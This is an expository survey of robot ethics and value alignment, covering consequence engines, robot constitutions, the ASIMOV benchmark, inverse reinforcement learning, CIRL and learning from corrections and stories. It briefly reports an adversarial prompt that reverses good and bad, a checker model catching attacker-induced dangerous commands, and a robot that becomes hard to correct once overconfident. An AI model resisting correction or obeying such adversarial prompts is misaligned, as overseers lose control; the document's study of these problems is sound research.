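Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave its robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which the group calls a consequence engine. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the engine with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the danger to both of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

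| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot then uses a rule to select an action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is safest for the person, so here it turns right and causes a low-speed collision. The rule resembles Asimov's First and Third Laws, but the designers replaced the word "harm" with a number.

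In the experiments, small wheeled robots called e-pucks served as the ethical robot and as stand-ins for humans. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm across that the stand-ins couldn't detect. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead. The ethical robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When a stand-in headed for the hole, the ethical robot intercepted it every time.

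Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in for a human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save at least one, but Winfield (2014) explains in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* that it sometimes set off towards one, then turned towards the other, and lost too much time to save either. Many of the successes depended on chance differences in starting time and position, which led the robot to detect one danger before the other.

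A rule to finish the rescue already under way would probably have prevented many of these failures. The team deliberately left out any rule for choosing between two people because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma, and because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. The single rule worked perfectly until two people needed help at once, which is not unusual in a hospital.

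The robot also relied on an external system that tracked everyone's position, a laptop that ran the simulation, and an arena layout that the designers had programmed in advance. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that consequences are easier to build into a robot than duties or virtues because a simulation can estimate them. That is true of collisions and falls into holes, but for the fallen patient, the engine would have to estimate how a hospital stay would affect her independence and express that effect as a number.

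The robot's behaviour also depends heavily on what its designers choose to score. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) calls the ethical sense of such a robot extremely fragile for this reason and notes that checking it takes expensive and careful experiments. In later work by Vanderelst and Winfield, a robot with a similar engine watched a player choose between buttons and waved its arms whenever she moved towards the wrong one. They made the same robot competitive by changing a single line of code, and aggressive by changing that line again.

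### AutoRT and the first robot constitution

In 2009, roboticists who were asked about building Asimov's laws into robots replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" The Andersons and Winfield avoided the problem by turning moral terms into numbers. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next, offer another way because they can take rules in English as input. A robot constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language that a robot's language model is told to apply before acting.

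The term "robot constitution" comes from Google DeepMind's AutoRT (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a system that sends robots around offices to collect practice data. *AutoRT* adapts the idea from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles. Each robot drives to a spot with objects it might handle. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the scene and names five objects. A language model uses this description and the constitution to propose tasks. A language model then checks each proposal against the constitution and either rejects it or assigns it to one of the robot's control methods, such as a learned policy or remote control by a human. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

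The constitution opens with a revised version of Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues deleted the clause about inaction because their robots could do little and they didn't want to bias them towards inaction. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people were more likely to endanger the robots than the reverse. Without the inaction clause, leaving the fallen patient on the floor no longer breaks the top rule, so the robot has to obey her and make no call.

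Other rules keep the robot away from living things, sharp objects, electrical equipment, anything heavier than a book, and any job that needs two arms. Such rules suit a robot that tidies office desks, but the ban on tasks involving humans would stop it from buying medicine from a pharmacist. If the designer removed that ban, the list would contain no rule about paying.

Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings attempted tasks about 77,000 times, with one person typically supervising three to five mobile robots. Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposed tasks by hand and found 31 that the system should have rejected. The check rejected 17 of these, or 55%, and the human operators refused the 14 it missed. The check also rejected 28 acceptable tasks.

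A harder test used five scenes with people, lifelike toy animals and sharp objects. Without a constitution, only 9 of 50 proposed tasks (18%) were safe and feasible. Including the constitution in the prompt for proposing tasks raised this to 35 of 50 (70%). When the checking step also used the constitution, 30 tasks passed and 25 of them (83%) were acceptable. The written rules helped, but one in six of the tasks that passed was still unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues say that people must supervise the robots because a prompt does not guarantee obedience. They also relied on ordinary engineering, with emergency stop buttons and joints that halt when they meet too much force.

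### Generating rules from photographs

A handful of people wrote AutoRT's rules, and they could not think of every hazard in an office. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to cover more hazards by generating rules from data. They aimed for semantic safety, which means avoiding harms that a robot can recognize only if it understands the situation, such as serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

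The researchers began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator produced the altered picture. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, cutting off a table leg might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing up after dinner. At the same time, the model wrote rules against the bad instructions, including "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

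This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. To turn them into a constitution, a language model goes through the list and adds a rule only if it covers something new and creates no ethical conflict with the rules already in the constitution. In another procedure, the model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For the surgery example, it softened Asimov's ban on injury into a duty to minimise harm.

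Sermanet and colleagues also used accident reports. They took 338,265 cases from American emergency departments in 2023 and had a model turn them into short scenarios with safer and riskier actions. Some questions in the ASIMOV benchmark come from these reports, and others are about pictures and moral dilemmas. The method can also derive rules from such reports, but the generated constitutions in the tests came only from images.

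The benchmark's alignment rate is the share of instructions on which the model's verdict matches human judgements of what is desirable. Sermanet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced, in two modes. In normal mode, it simply judged the instructions. In adversary mode, the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but to obey its constitution strictly. Adversary mode shows how well the written rules guide the model's verdicts when its own values are unreliable.

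| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best generated constitution beats no constitution by about 26 points on average, but nearly all of that gain comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, it adds 4.1 points and Asimov's laws add 1.5. The comparison is also uneven because the model judged whether an instruction violated the rules when it had a constitution, and whether the instruction was desirable when it didn't. The adversarial prompt reverses the desirability judgment much more easily, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the model without a constitution at a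 disadvantage.

Amendments usually helped. Five rounds of them raised the average for one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. But amending Asimov's laws made them worse, perhaps because a duty to minimise harm leaves more to the reader's judgement than an outright ban does.

The rules carried over to situations unlike the ones they came from. On the questions based on accident reports, six rules generated from pictures of homes and offices raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%.

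### Incomplete rules and models that interpret them

The standard objection to written rules is that no list covers everything, and a machine may apply a rule in a way its author never meant. The reply is that a language model doesn't need a complete list, because it can interpret vague terms in context. It has learned from text how people use the word "harm" and can usually distinguish a surgeon's cut from a stabbing.

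The results partly support this reply. In normal mode, a three-word constitution, "Do no harm", scored 86.3%, almost as high as the one with nearly 300,000 characters. But the model scored 83.6% with no constitution at all, so most of the judgement was its own. Another short constitution, which appealed to the idea of a good person, scored 88.8% after one amendment, better than the long one, but fell to 61.3% in adversary mode. A vague rule gives little protection unless the model that reads it already has decent values.

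More specific rules work better because a model can apply them without any view about goodness, as with Sermanet and colleagues' example of a rule against leaving a fenced area. But specific rules are also the most likely to be wrong in a different setting. The generation process produced a rule that a robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which might make sense in a hospital but would keep a robot on the pharmacy errand from opening the door. Designers can correct such rules by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review and edit every constitution for the place where the robot will work.

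Models can also misapply sensible rules. In a live demonstration, the system flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule to protect fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg under a rule against harming living things, though Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral question on which people differ. The same rules can have opposite effects on different models. On the accident questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. These differences are small and may be noise, but a designer can't assume that a constitution tested on one model will work the same way on another.

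One of the generated constitutions, with 64 rules, requires the robot to respect the privacy and property of others. That should rule out stealing the medicine, and a language model can work this out without a separate rule for pharmacies. The privacy rule is less helpful in the dispute between the patient and her daughter over the prescriptions. The same constitution requires the robot to communicate any concerns to "the appropriate personnel", and the daughter may think that means her. The language model then has to use unwritten values to choose between the two rules.

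Even a clear rule has no effect if the model ignores it. In adversary mode, the model still disagreed with people on about 19% of instructions, even with the best constitution and an explicit order to follow it strictly. Sermanet and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety brain", a second model that checks commands before they reach the robot's body. They tried this check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command. Without a constitution or special prompting, the second model caught five of the seven. With one of the amended constitutions, it caught all seven. But it also caught all seven without a constitution when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Having a second model check the first may matter more than the constitution it uses, provided that the attacker hasn't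 tricked the second model too.

Work from 2026 continues with both written principles and formal rules. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study of robot planners, puts a constitution of 63 rules into every request to the model, and several of them match Sermanet and colleagues' generated rules word for word. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that the notion of safety has to become more nuanced as robots become more capable, and that designers must build it in from the beginning. (Later tests of semantic safety belong with the question of how to check alignment.)

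*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules outside the language model. Like Winfield's robot, it predicts how each action would affect the surroundings. It then applies legal rules written in a logic that allows one rule to override another, much as the Andersons' duties do, and the result limits which movements the robot's motion planner may choose. The planner cannot bypass a rule through its own reasoning, as a language model might. However, the logic depends on facts from other parts of the system. A rule against taking unpaid goods will stop the robot at the pharmacy counter only if one of those parts can recognise that nobody has paid for the box.

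## Can a robot learn values from what people do and choose?

A designer who can't write down every rule can have the robot infer what people value from their behaviour. In the pharmacy example, the robot could have gone along and watched its owner fill her own prescriptions before she became too ill to leave the house. She never told it that customers wait their turn and pay, but it would have seen her do both. Watching is also safer than learning by trial and error, because the robot doesn't have to push past people to learn that they mind.

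### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the agent works out a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. It starts with a record of what somebody did and a description of the setting (its states, the available actions and where each action leads). From these it infers a reward function that explains the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour would be a good way to collect that reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes its definition from Ng and Russell (2000), who described the task as determining the reward function that an observed actor is optimising.

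According to the blog post *AI Ethics*, learning values from people's behaviour is appealing because designers no longer have to write down every small norm or keep retuning a reward, and because the robot's estimate of those values should improve as it sees more behaviour.

The robot could also copy what the owner does. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that a reward function is usually a more compact description of a task and transfers better to new settings. In a different pharmacy, a robot that copied the owner's 15 steps would walk into a shelf, but one that had learned that she values waiting her turn could look for the end of the queue.

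Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding 10 points to every route's total, or doubling all the totals, leaves the best route unchanged. But a reward function that gives every route zero also fits, because it makes every route optimal, including the owner's. Even a sensible explanation may be wrong. The owner may queue because she thinks it fair, because she fears a scolding, or because she enjoys the chat. These motives produce the same behaviour at a busy counter but might not at an unattended self-service till.

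Early IRL algorithms chose among the candidate rewards with a rule of thumb, such as picking the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Observing the person in more settings also helps, and enough variety can remove this kind of ambiguity, provided she always acts optimally.

### Two visits to the pharmacy

People don't always act optimally, so most current methods assume that they choose noisily. If θ stands for the owner's reward function, the chance that she takes a particular action is

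P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot divides by the total over all available actions to make the chances add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action.

The robot then applies Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in the light of evidence:

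P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the robot's belief before it saw the action.

Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of one half to each of two hypotheses, that the owner values courtesy or that she values speed. She can queue or push in. Queueing is worth 2 points more to her than pushing in if she values courtesy, and 2 points less if she values speed. With β = 1, an owner who values courtesy queues with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and one who values speed queues with probability of about 0.12.

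| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that she queues | Belief after she queues once | Belief after she queues twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prizes courtesy | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| She prizes speed | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Each time the robot sees her queue, it multiplies the odds that she values courtesy by e², about 7.4. If she pushes in on a third visit, it divides the odds by the same factor, and its belief that she values courtesy returns to 0.88.

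The result depends heavily on the assumed β. At β = 5, seeing her queue once raises the robot's belief that she values courtesy to 0.99995, but if she instead pushes in because she feels faint, the belief drops to 0.00005. The result also depends on the robot knowing what she could have done. If a barrier at the shop makes pushing in impossible, both kinds of owner queue every time, and the robot learns nothing about her values from seeing her queue.

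### A reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in having a robot watch a person, learn her reward function and act on it. First, the robot shouldn't adopt her wishes as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not want coffee itself. Second, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes she is doing the task alone, not teaching the robot. An efficient demonstration is often a poor lesson, and a good teacher would slow down, explain, and show the learner where the spare coffee is.

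They therefore propose cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), but only the human knows its parameters, θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human. Both earn more reward when the robot understands θ, so the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn without being told to.

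A small example shows why teaching the robot is useful. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that expects her to choose this way infers that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

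Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated grid. A simulated human steered a robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot drove itself from a random starting point. When the human acted purely as an expert, she went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When she instead chose her route to be informative, she visited several good areas. The informative routes did better on all three of the paper's measures across 500 randomly drawn reward functions.

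Asking can be worthwhile for a similar reason. In the pharmacy example, the owner loses 2 points if the robot makes the wrong choice between queueing and pushing in. A robot that has never seen her shop has an even chance of choosing wrongly, so a truthful answer from her is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. After it has seen her queue once, the chance of a wrong choice falls to 0.12 and an answer is worth 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 points. After two visits, an answer is worth about 0.04 points. If the bother of each question takes away 0.1 points, the robot should ask after one visit but not after two.

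The same uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer to its owner. Suppose it starts to push in and she calls it back. If the robot assigns some probability to her valuing courtesy, her call is evidence about the reward it is trying to maximise, and stopping is probably the better choice. If it started with zero probability for courtesy, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever she does, and the robot has no reason to stop. The incentive to defer therefore lasts only while the robot is uncertain, and a confident robot whose hypotheses omit her actual values may be hard to correct.

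In CIRL, a robot is aligned when its actions help maximise the human's actual reward, even if it doesn't yet know that reward. Alignment therefore depends on both the human and the robot, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) calls it "fundamentally a multi-agent problem". Riedl and Harrison instead define alignment in terms of which goals the agent can pursue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", rather than machines whose designers install a fixed purpose.

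The definition has a gap because the game includes only one human. The pharmacist's interests count only if the robot's owner cares about them, so a robot that robs the pharmacy for a thief can count as perfectly aligned under this definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention extending the game to groups with competing objectives as a possible next step.

The original method also requires a lot of computation, because finding the best joint strategy means planning the human's action for every reward she might have. With 5 possible actions and 10 possible rewards, that makes 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, plans for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the human's knowledge of her own reward, and its method no longer requires her to be perfectly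 rational. Another difficulty is that to teach well, she has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes this and adds that an ordinary demonstration may be easier.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, dropped another unrealistic assumption, that the human can see what the robot believes. Their simulated human estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions. In one test, she picks ingredients for a dish and the robot has to work out which dish she wants. At β = 0.5, her choices were so random that the robot never settled on an answer. At β = 10, her estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 80 steps, compared with 140 at β = 5 and 260 at β = 1. Yet the robot ended up more confident of the right dish at β = 5 than at β =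 10. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly rational person (high β) is worse at teaching through her actions. However, they tested only simulated people, and they use "robot" for any AI agent.

### Comparisons and corrections

A patient who can't leave the house can't demonstrate how to queue. She can, however, watch two clips of a robot in a shop and say which she prefers. The Bradley-Terry formula turns such choices into rewards:

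P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1. R(A) is the total reward for everything that happens in clip A. If she prefers the queueing clip to the pushing-in clip three times out of four, the gap between their rewards is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If she also prefers pushing in to theft three times out of four, the formula predicts she will prefer queueing to theft nine times out of ten, which the designer can check by asking her.

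In practice, a neural network usually computes R, and training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. This is the reward-learning step in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Li and colleagues object that feedback in such methods often lags behind events, which makes the methods hard to use while a person and a robot work together. The formula also can't distinguish a person who finds two options equally good from one who can't rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this problem for preferences in general.

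People can give a robot arm faster feedback by pushing it. If an arm carrying a cup of coffee across a desk passes 10 cm from a laptop, someone might push it out to 30 cm. The robot can treat the push as a comparison in which the person prefers the new path to the old one, and give more weight to distance from the laptop.

A push is an imprecise signal, though. If it also lifts the cup by 5 cm, the robot may conclude that she likes cups high in the air. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites two papers on such corrections by Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan. In the second, the robot learns about one feature at a time. She could also move the laptop instead. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats changes to the robot's surroundings as another kind of correction.

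Physical corrections also differ in timing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses data from an earlier study in which 120 people from a university community watched a robot move and could intervene whenever they liked. They made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 episodes, so they left the robot alone more than half the time. Their first corrections came at many points in the movement. An early push may mean that the robot is heading for the wrong object, and a late one may mean that it is handling the right object badly. But a late push may also come from someone who wasn't paying attention.

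The participants believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for successful trials. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full bonus. The data therefore show how people correct a robot they think is learning, but can't show whether they would have been content with what it learned.

### Experiments on learning while people watch

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on two-way alignment. Participants played a browser game in which a human commander works with three robot scouts. The scouts have to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. At the start, the commander receives a percentage weight for each goal, but the scouts don't see these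 weights.

In each round, every scout proposes a move and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts assume she is more likely to accept proposals that fit her values. They also assume she is trying to teach them, so they consider why she gave this combination of answers rather than one of the other seven possible combinations.

Yuan and colleagues randomly divided 135 participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also got a one-sentence reason for each, and the third got a fuller account of gains, costs and the scouts' current estimate of each participant's priorities. The measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (identical).

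| Group | Tau between the scouts' estimate and the true values | Did the commander get better at judging what the scouts believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | Yes, levelling off after 75% of the game |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | Yes, levelling off after 50% of the game |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the scouts put 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, while 0.2 means 60% and guessing would get 50%. The scouts learned the same way in all three groups, so the improvement came from the commanders, who gave more useful answers when they knew the reasons for a proposal. Longer explanations helped people understand the scouts but did not significantly improve what the scouts learned. With only eight possible answers per round, a brief explanation may have been enough to find the best one.

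Even the best group's result is modest for a game with four goals. The scouts were software on a screen, and the experimenters assigned the commander's values, so she had none of her own at stake. Assigning the values let the experimenters score the robot's estimate, but it left out the harder problem of people being unsure what they want.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a more recent study, has the same limitation. Participants used words and demonstrations to correct what a seven-jointed robot arm had learned, and they saw its current movement next to a target movement that the researchers had computed from a known reward. They watched a simulation because some of the comparison methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later ran the learning on a physical arm, using the participants' corrections and experts' demonstrations,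 and report that it had learned the right reward by the end of the sequence.

Explanations did not significantly affect how much participants in Yuan and colleagues' study trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination and seldom risked a catastrophe. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) studied a task with conflicting goals and found that people in high-risk scenarios trust a robot more if it adapts its values to theirs. Both results make sense if people start to care about a robot's priorities when a mistake could hurt them.

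Learning from passive observation is also difficult because people behave differently once the robot joins in. The effect can be large, as household tests by Patel and Chernova show. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a robot makes the moves the resident wants and falls when it makes others. Two earlier systems scored 0.634 and 0.677 against a fixed record of a resident's routine, but only 0.216 and 0.002 against a simulated resident who reacted to each move.

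Two things go wrong. A misplaced bowl puts the home in a state the robot never saw in training, which leads to further errors. Also, a resident who no longer has to fetch the bowl goes on to something else. Patel and Chernova's own system, which infers the resident's goals as well as her next move, scored 0.388. These residents were simulated too, so the drop might be larger or smaller with real people. But the drop supports the CIRL view that a robot should treat the person as another player who will respond to what it does.

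### Can a robot tell a bias from a value?

Suppose the owner values courtesy but pushes ahead of others whenever she is in pain, and regrets it afterwards. With the same numbers as before, a robot that watches three visits when she is in pain lowers its probability that she values courtesy from 0.5 to about 0.002. The noisy-choice model treats lapses as random errors that even out, so the robot wrongly concludes that her regular behaviour when in pain reflects her values.

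Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem goes deeper than one badly chosen model. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns her reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. The robot observes only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. Three explanations of an owner who always queues are:

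| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To queue | She picks the best action | Queues |
| To avoid queueing | She picks the worst action | Queues |
| Nothing | She queues regardless of what she wants | Queues |

More observation can't resolve this ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot can already predict her behaviour perfectly. The noisy-choice formula has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of β and all the values leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the robot in the worked example had assumed β = −1, seeing her queue once would have lowered its belief that she values courtesy to 0.12.

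Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to tell the robot what its owner values. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language. The second explanation in the table is the first with two minus signs added, so its program is hardly longer. A realistic account of the owner, including her pain, forgetfulness and regrets, would probably be longer than any of the three.

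Without any assumptions about the planner, the robot can't rule out choosing a policy that loses at least half as much as the worst possible one, but nobody seriously proposes doing without assumptions. Everyone agrees that people don't systematically choose what they like least, so a designer can require β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of solution and call such additions normative assumptions. They observe that people often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people already share some of these assumptions.

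The owner's behaviour in pain is a harder case. A designer could add a rule that choices made in severe pain count for less, and some IRL methods do model particular biases, such as short-sightedness. But the same rule might discount a patient's considered wish for stronger painkillers. The robot could ask the owner whether she approves of pushing in. But her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if the robot assumes that she usually means what she says, which is reasonable but can't be learned by watching her. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning values from people, as long as somebody first decides what counts as a mistake.

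### Features missing from the robot's list

Most of these methods build the reward from a list of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the number of steps or the price. The robot learns a weight for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum. The robot can't learn to take into account anything that isn't on the list.

Suppose the list contains only steps and price, and the owner takes 15 steps to queue and pay when she could have pushed in and paid the same price after 11. The only difference the robot can detect is the four extra steps. It may infer that she likes walking and take a detour when bringing her medicine home. Or it may infer that she chooses almost at random, set β close to zero and learn very little from anything she does.

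A robot can also fail to learn a feature that is on its list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup. She concentrates on keeping it upright and avoiding collisions, so her distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop or had too much else to attend to.

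Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own β, which measures how much attention she paid to it. The probability of a demonstration depends on the product of each feature's β and its weight, so a weight of 10 with β = 0.1 gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 with β = 1. When β is zero, any weight fits equally well.

Their solution is for the robot to ask for more demonstrations when it is unsure whether a feature matters. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated robots that either pursued the feature or ignored it. A language model helps to exclude features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests demonstrations with that feature in mind. If the distance still varies, it is more likely that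 the person doesn't care about it.

In simulation, these targeted questions recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or further passive observation. With a physical arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after being told which features the robot was unsure about than after getting no guidance or only watching it move. But the method still begins with a list of candidate features. A language model could well suggest "place in the queue" for a pharmacy, since people often write about queues. It is less likely to suggest a concern specific to one household, such as the patient's wish that her daughter not see the label on the bottle.

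### Norms that depend on what happened earlier

Two robots stand at the pharmacy door, each holding a box of medicine, but only one has paid. If a state includes only the robot's location and what it is holding, both robots are in the same state, so a reward function that scores single states must give them the same reward. The 10-point penalty for leaving without paying worked in the original errand only because the state also recorded whether the robot had paid.

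In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) object to IRL as a route to ethical machines on the grounds that norms unavoidably involve time and that moral judgement also involves counterfactuals, or what would have happened under other circumstances. For instance, it is acceptable for a customer to take a leaflet from the counter without asking because the pharmacist would have said yes, but a record of what happened would not include her answer because nobody asked her.

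The usual reply is to include the history in the state. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can in principle encode everything that has happened so far. Then "at the door with a paid box" and "at the door with an unpaid box" are different states, and IRL can learn different rewards for them. But each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 20 such facts multiply it by about a million. A designer can limit the number by recording only the facts that matter, but she has to know which norms apply before the robot has learned them. This resembles the problem of missing features.

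Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a different way to keep a robot from robbing a pharmacy. Their method leaves the task reward unchanged and adds a correction based on records of ordinary human behaviour, assuming that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. The robot loses points for taking an action that people almost never take, if it is more likely than people to take it. It gains points for doing something that people nearly always do but that it tends to neglect.

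In one of Wu and Lin's simulations, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward depends only on the milk and the number of steps, so 48,620 routes tie for best, and many of them run over a baby. With the correction, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the simulated humans it had learned from. Wu and Lin generated those humans as random walkers who obeyed the two baby rules 95% of the time. Real people follow such rules less reliably, and in a shop where most customers push in, a robot trained this way would not learn to queue.

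Wu and Lin suggest dealing with complex norms over time by keeping a record of human behaviour and updating it as new observations arrive. If the pharmacy replaced its queue with numbered tickets, the robot would then stop following the old norm. But this wouldn't distinguish the two robots at the door, because the milk robot's state is just its position in the room, and an updated record of what people do in each position still doesn't show who has paid.

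Arnold and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a hybrid design that can represent norms explicitly. On the errand, a written norm could require the robot to pay before leaving, while IRL could learn which brand the patient prefers and how long she is willing to wait. The written norms would again be subject to incompleteness and misapplication, but they would govern less of the robot's behavior. Another option is to replace demonstrations with stories, which show that the customer paid before she left because they relate events in order.

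## How can stories be turned into a reward for a robot?

Quixote, Riedl and Harrison's system, learns from stories, so a patient who can't leave the house could teach it about a trip to the pharmacy by describing one. Harrison and colleagues note that demonstrations can be especially hard for elderly and disabled people to give, and that a demonstrator has to know the place where the agent will act. A storyteller doesn't need to know the place, but may leave out steps that seem obvious, and two people will describe the same step in different words.

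The original 2016 paper from Georgia Tech starts from the broad hypothesis that a machine able to read and understand stories can learn a culture's tacit values. Quixote itself only uses short accounts of one everyday task. It works out which events usually happen and in what order, then rewards an agent for following one of those orders.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains what somebody did. Harrison and colleagues instead treat the stories as defining a space of acceptable behaviour. The agent doesn't have to reproduce every story and can choose whichever acceptable route suits its surroundings, usually the quickest.

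### Scheherazade: from short stories to a plot graph

The first stage comes from Scheherazade, an earlier system that creates interactive stories for games. In *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012) collected 60 accounts of a bank robbery from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Software of the time processed complicated sentences poorly, so the workers had to use one event and one verb per sentence and avoid pronouns. They wrote sentences like "John entered the bank. John approached Sally."

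Scheherazade then groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing, and each group becomes an event. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, compared the sentences' verbs, nouns and positions in the story. Position matters because nearly identical sentences can describe different events, such as waiting in line for tickets and later for popcorn on a date at the cinema.

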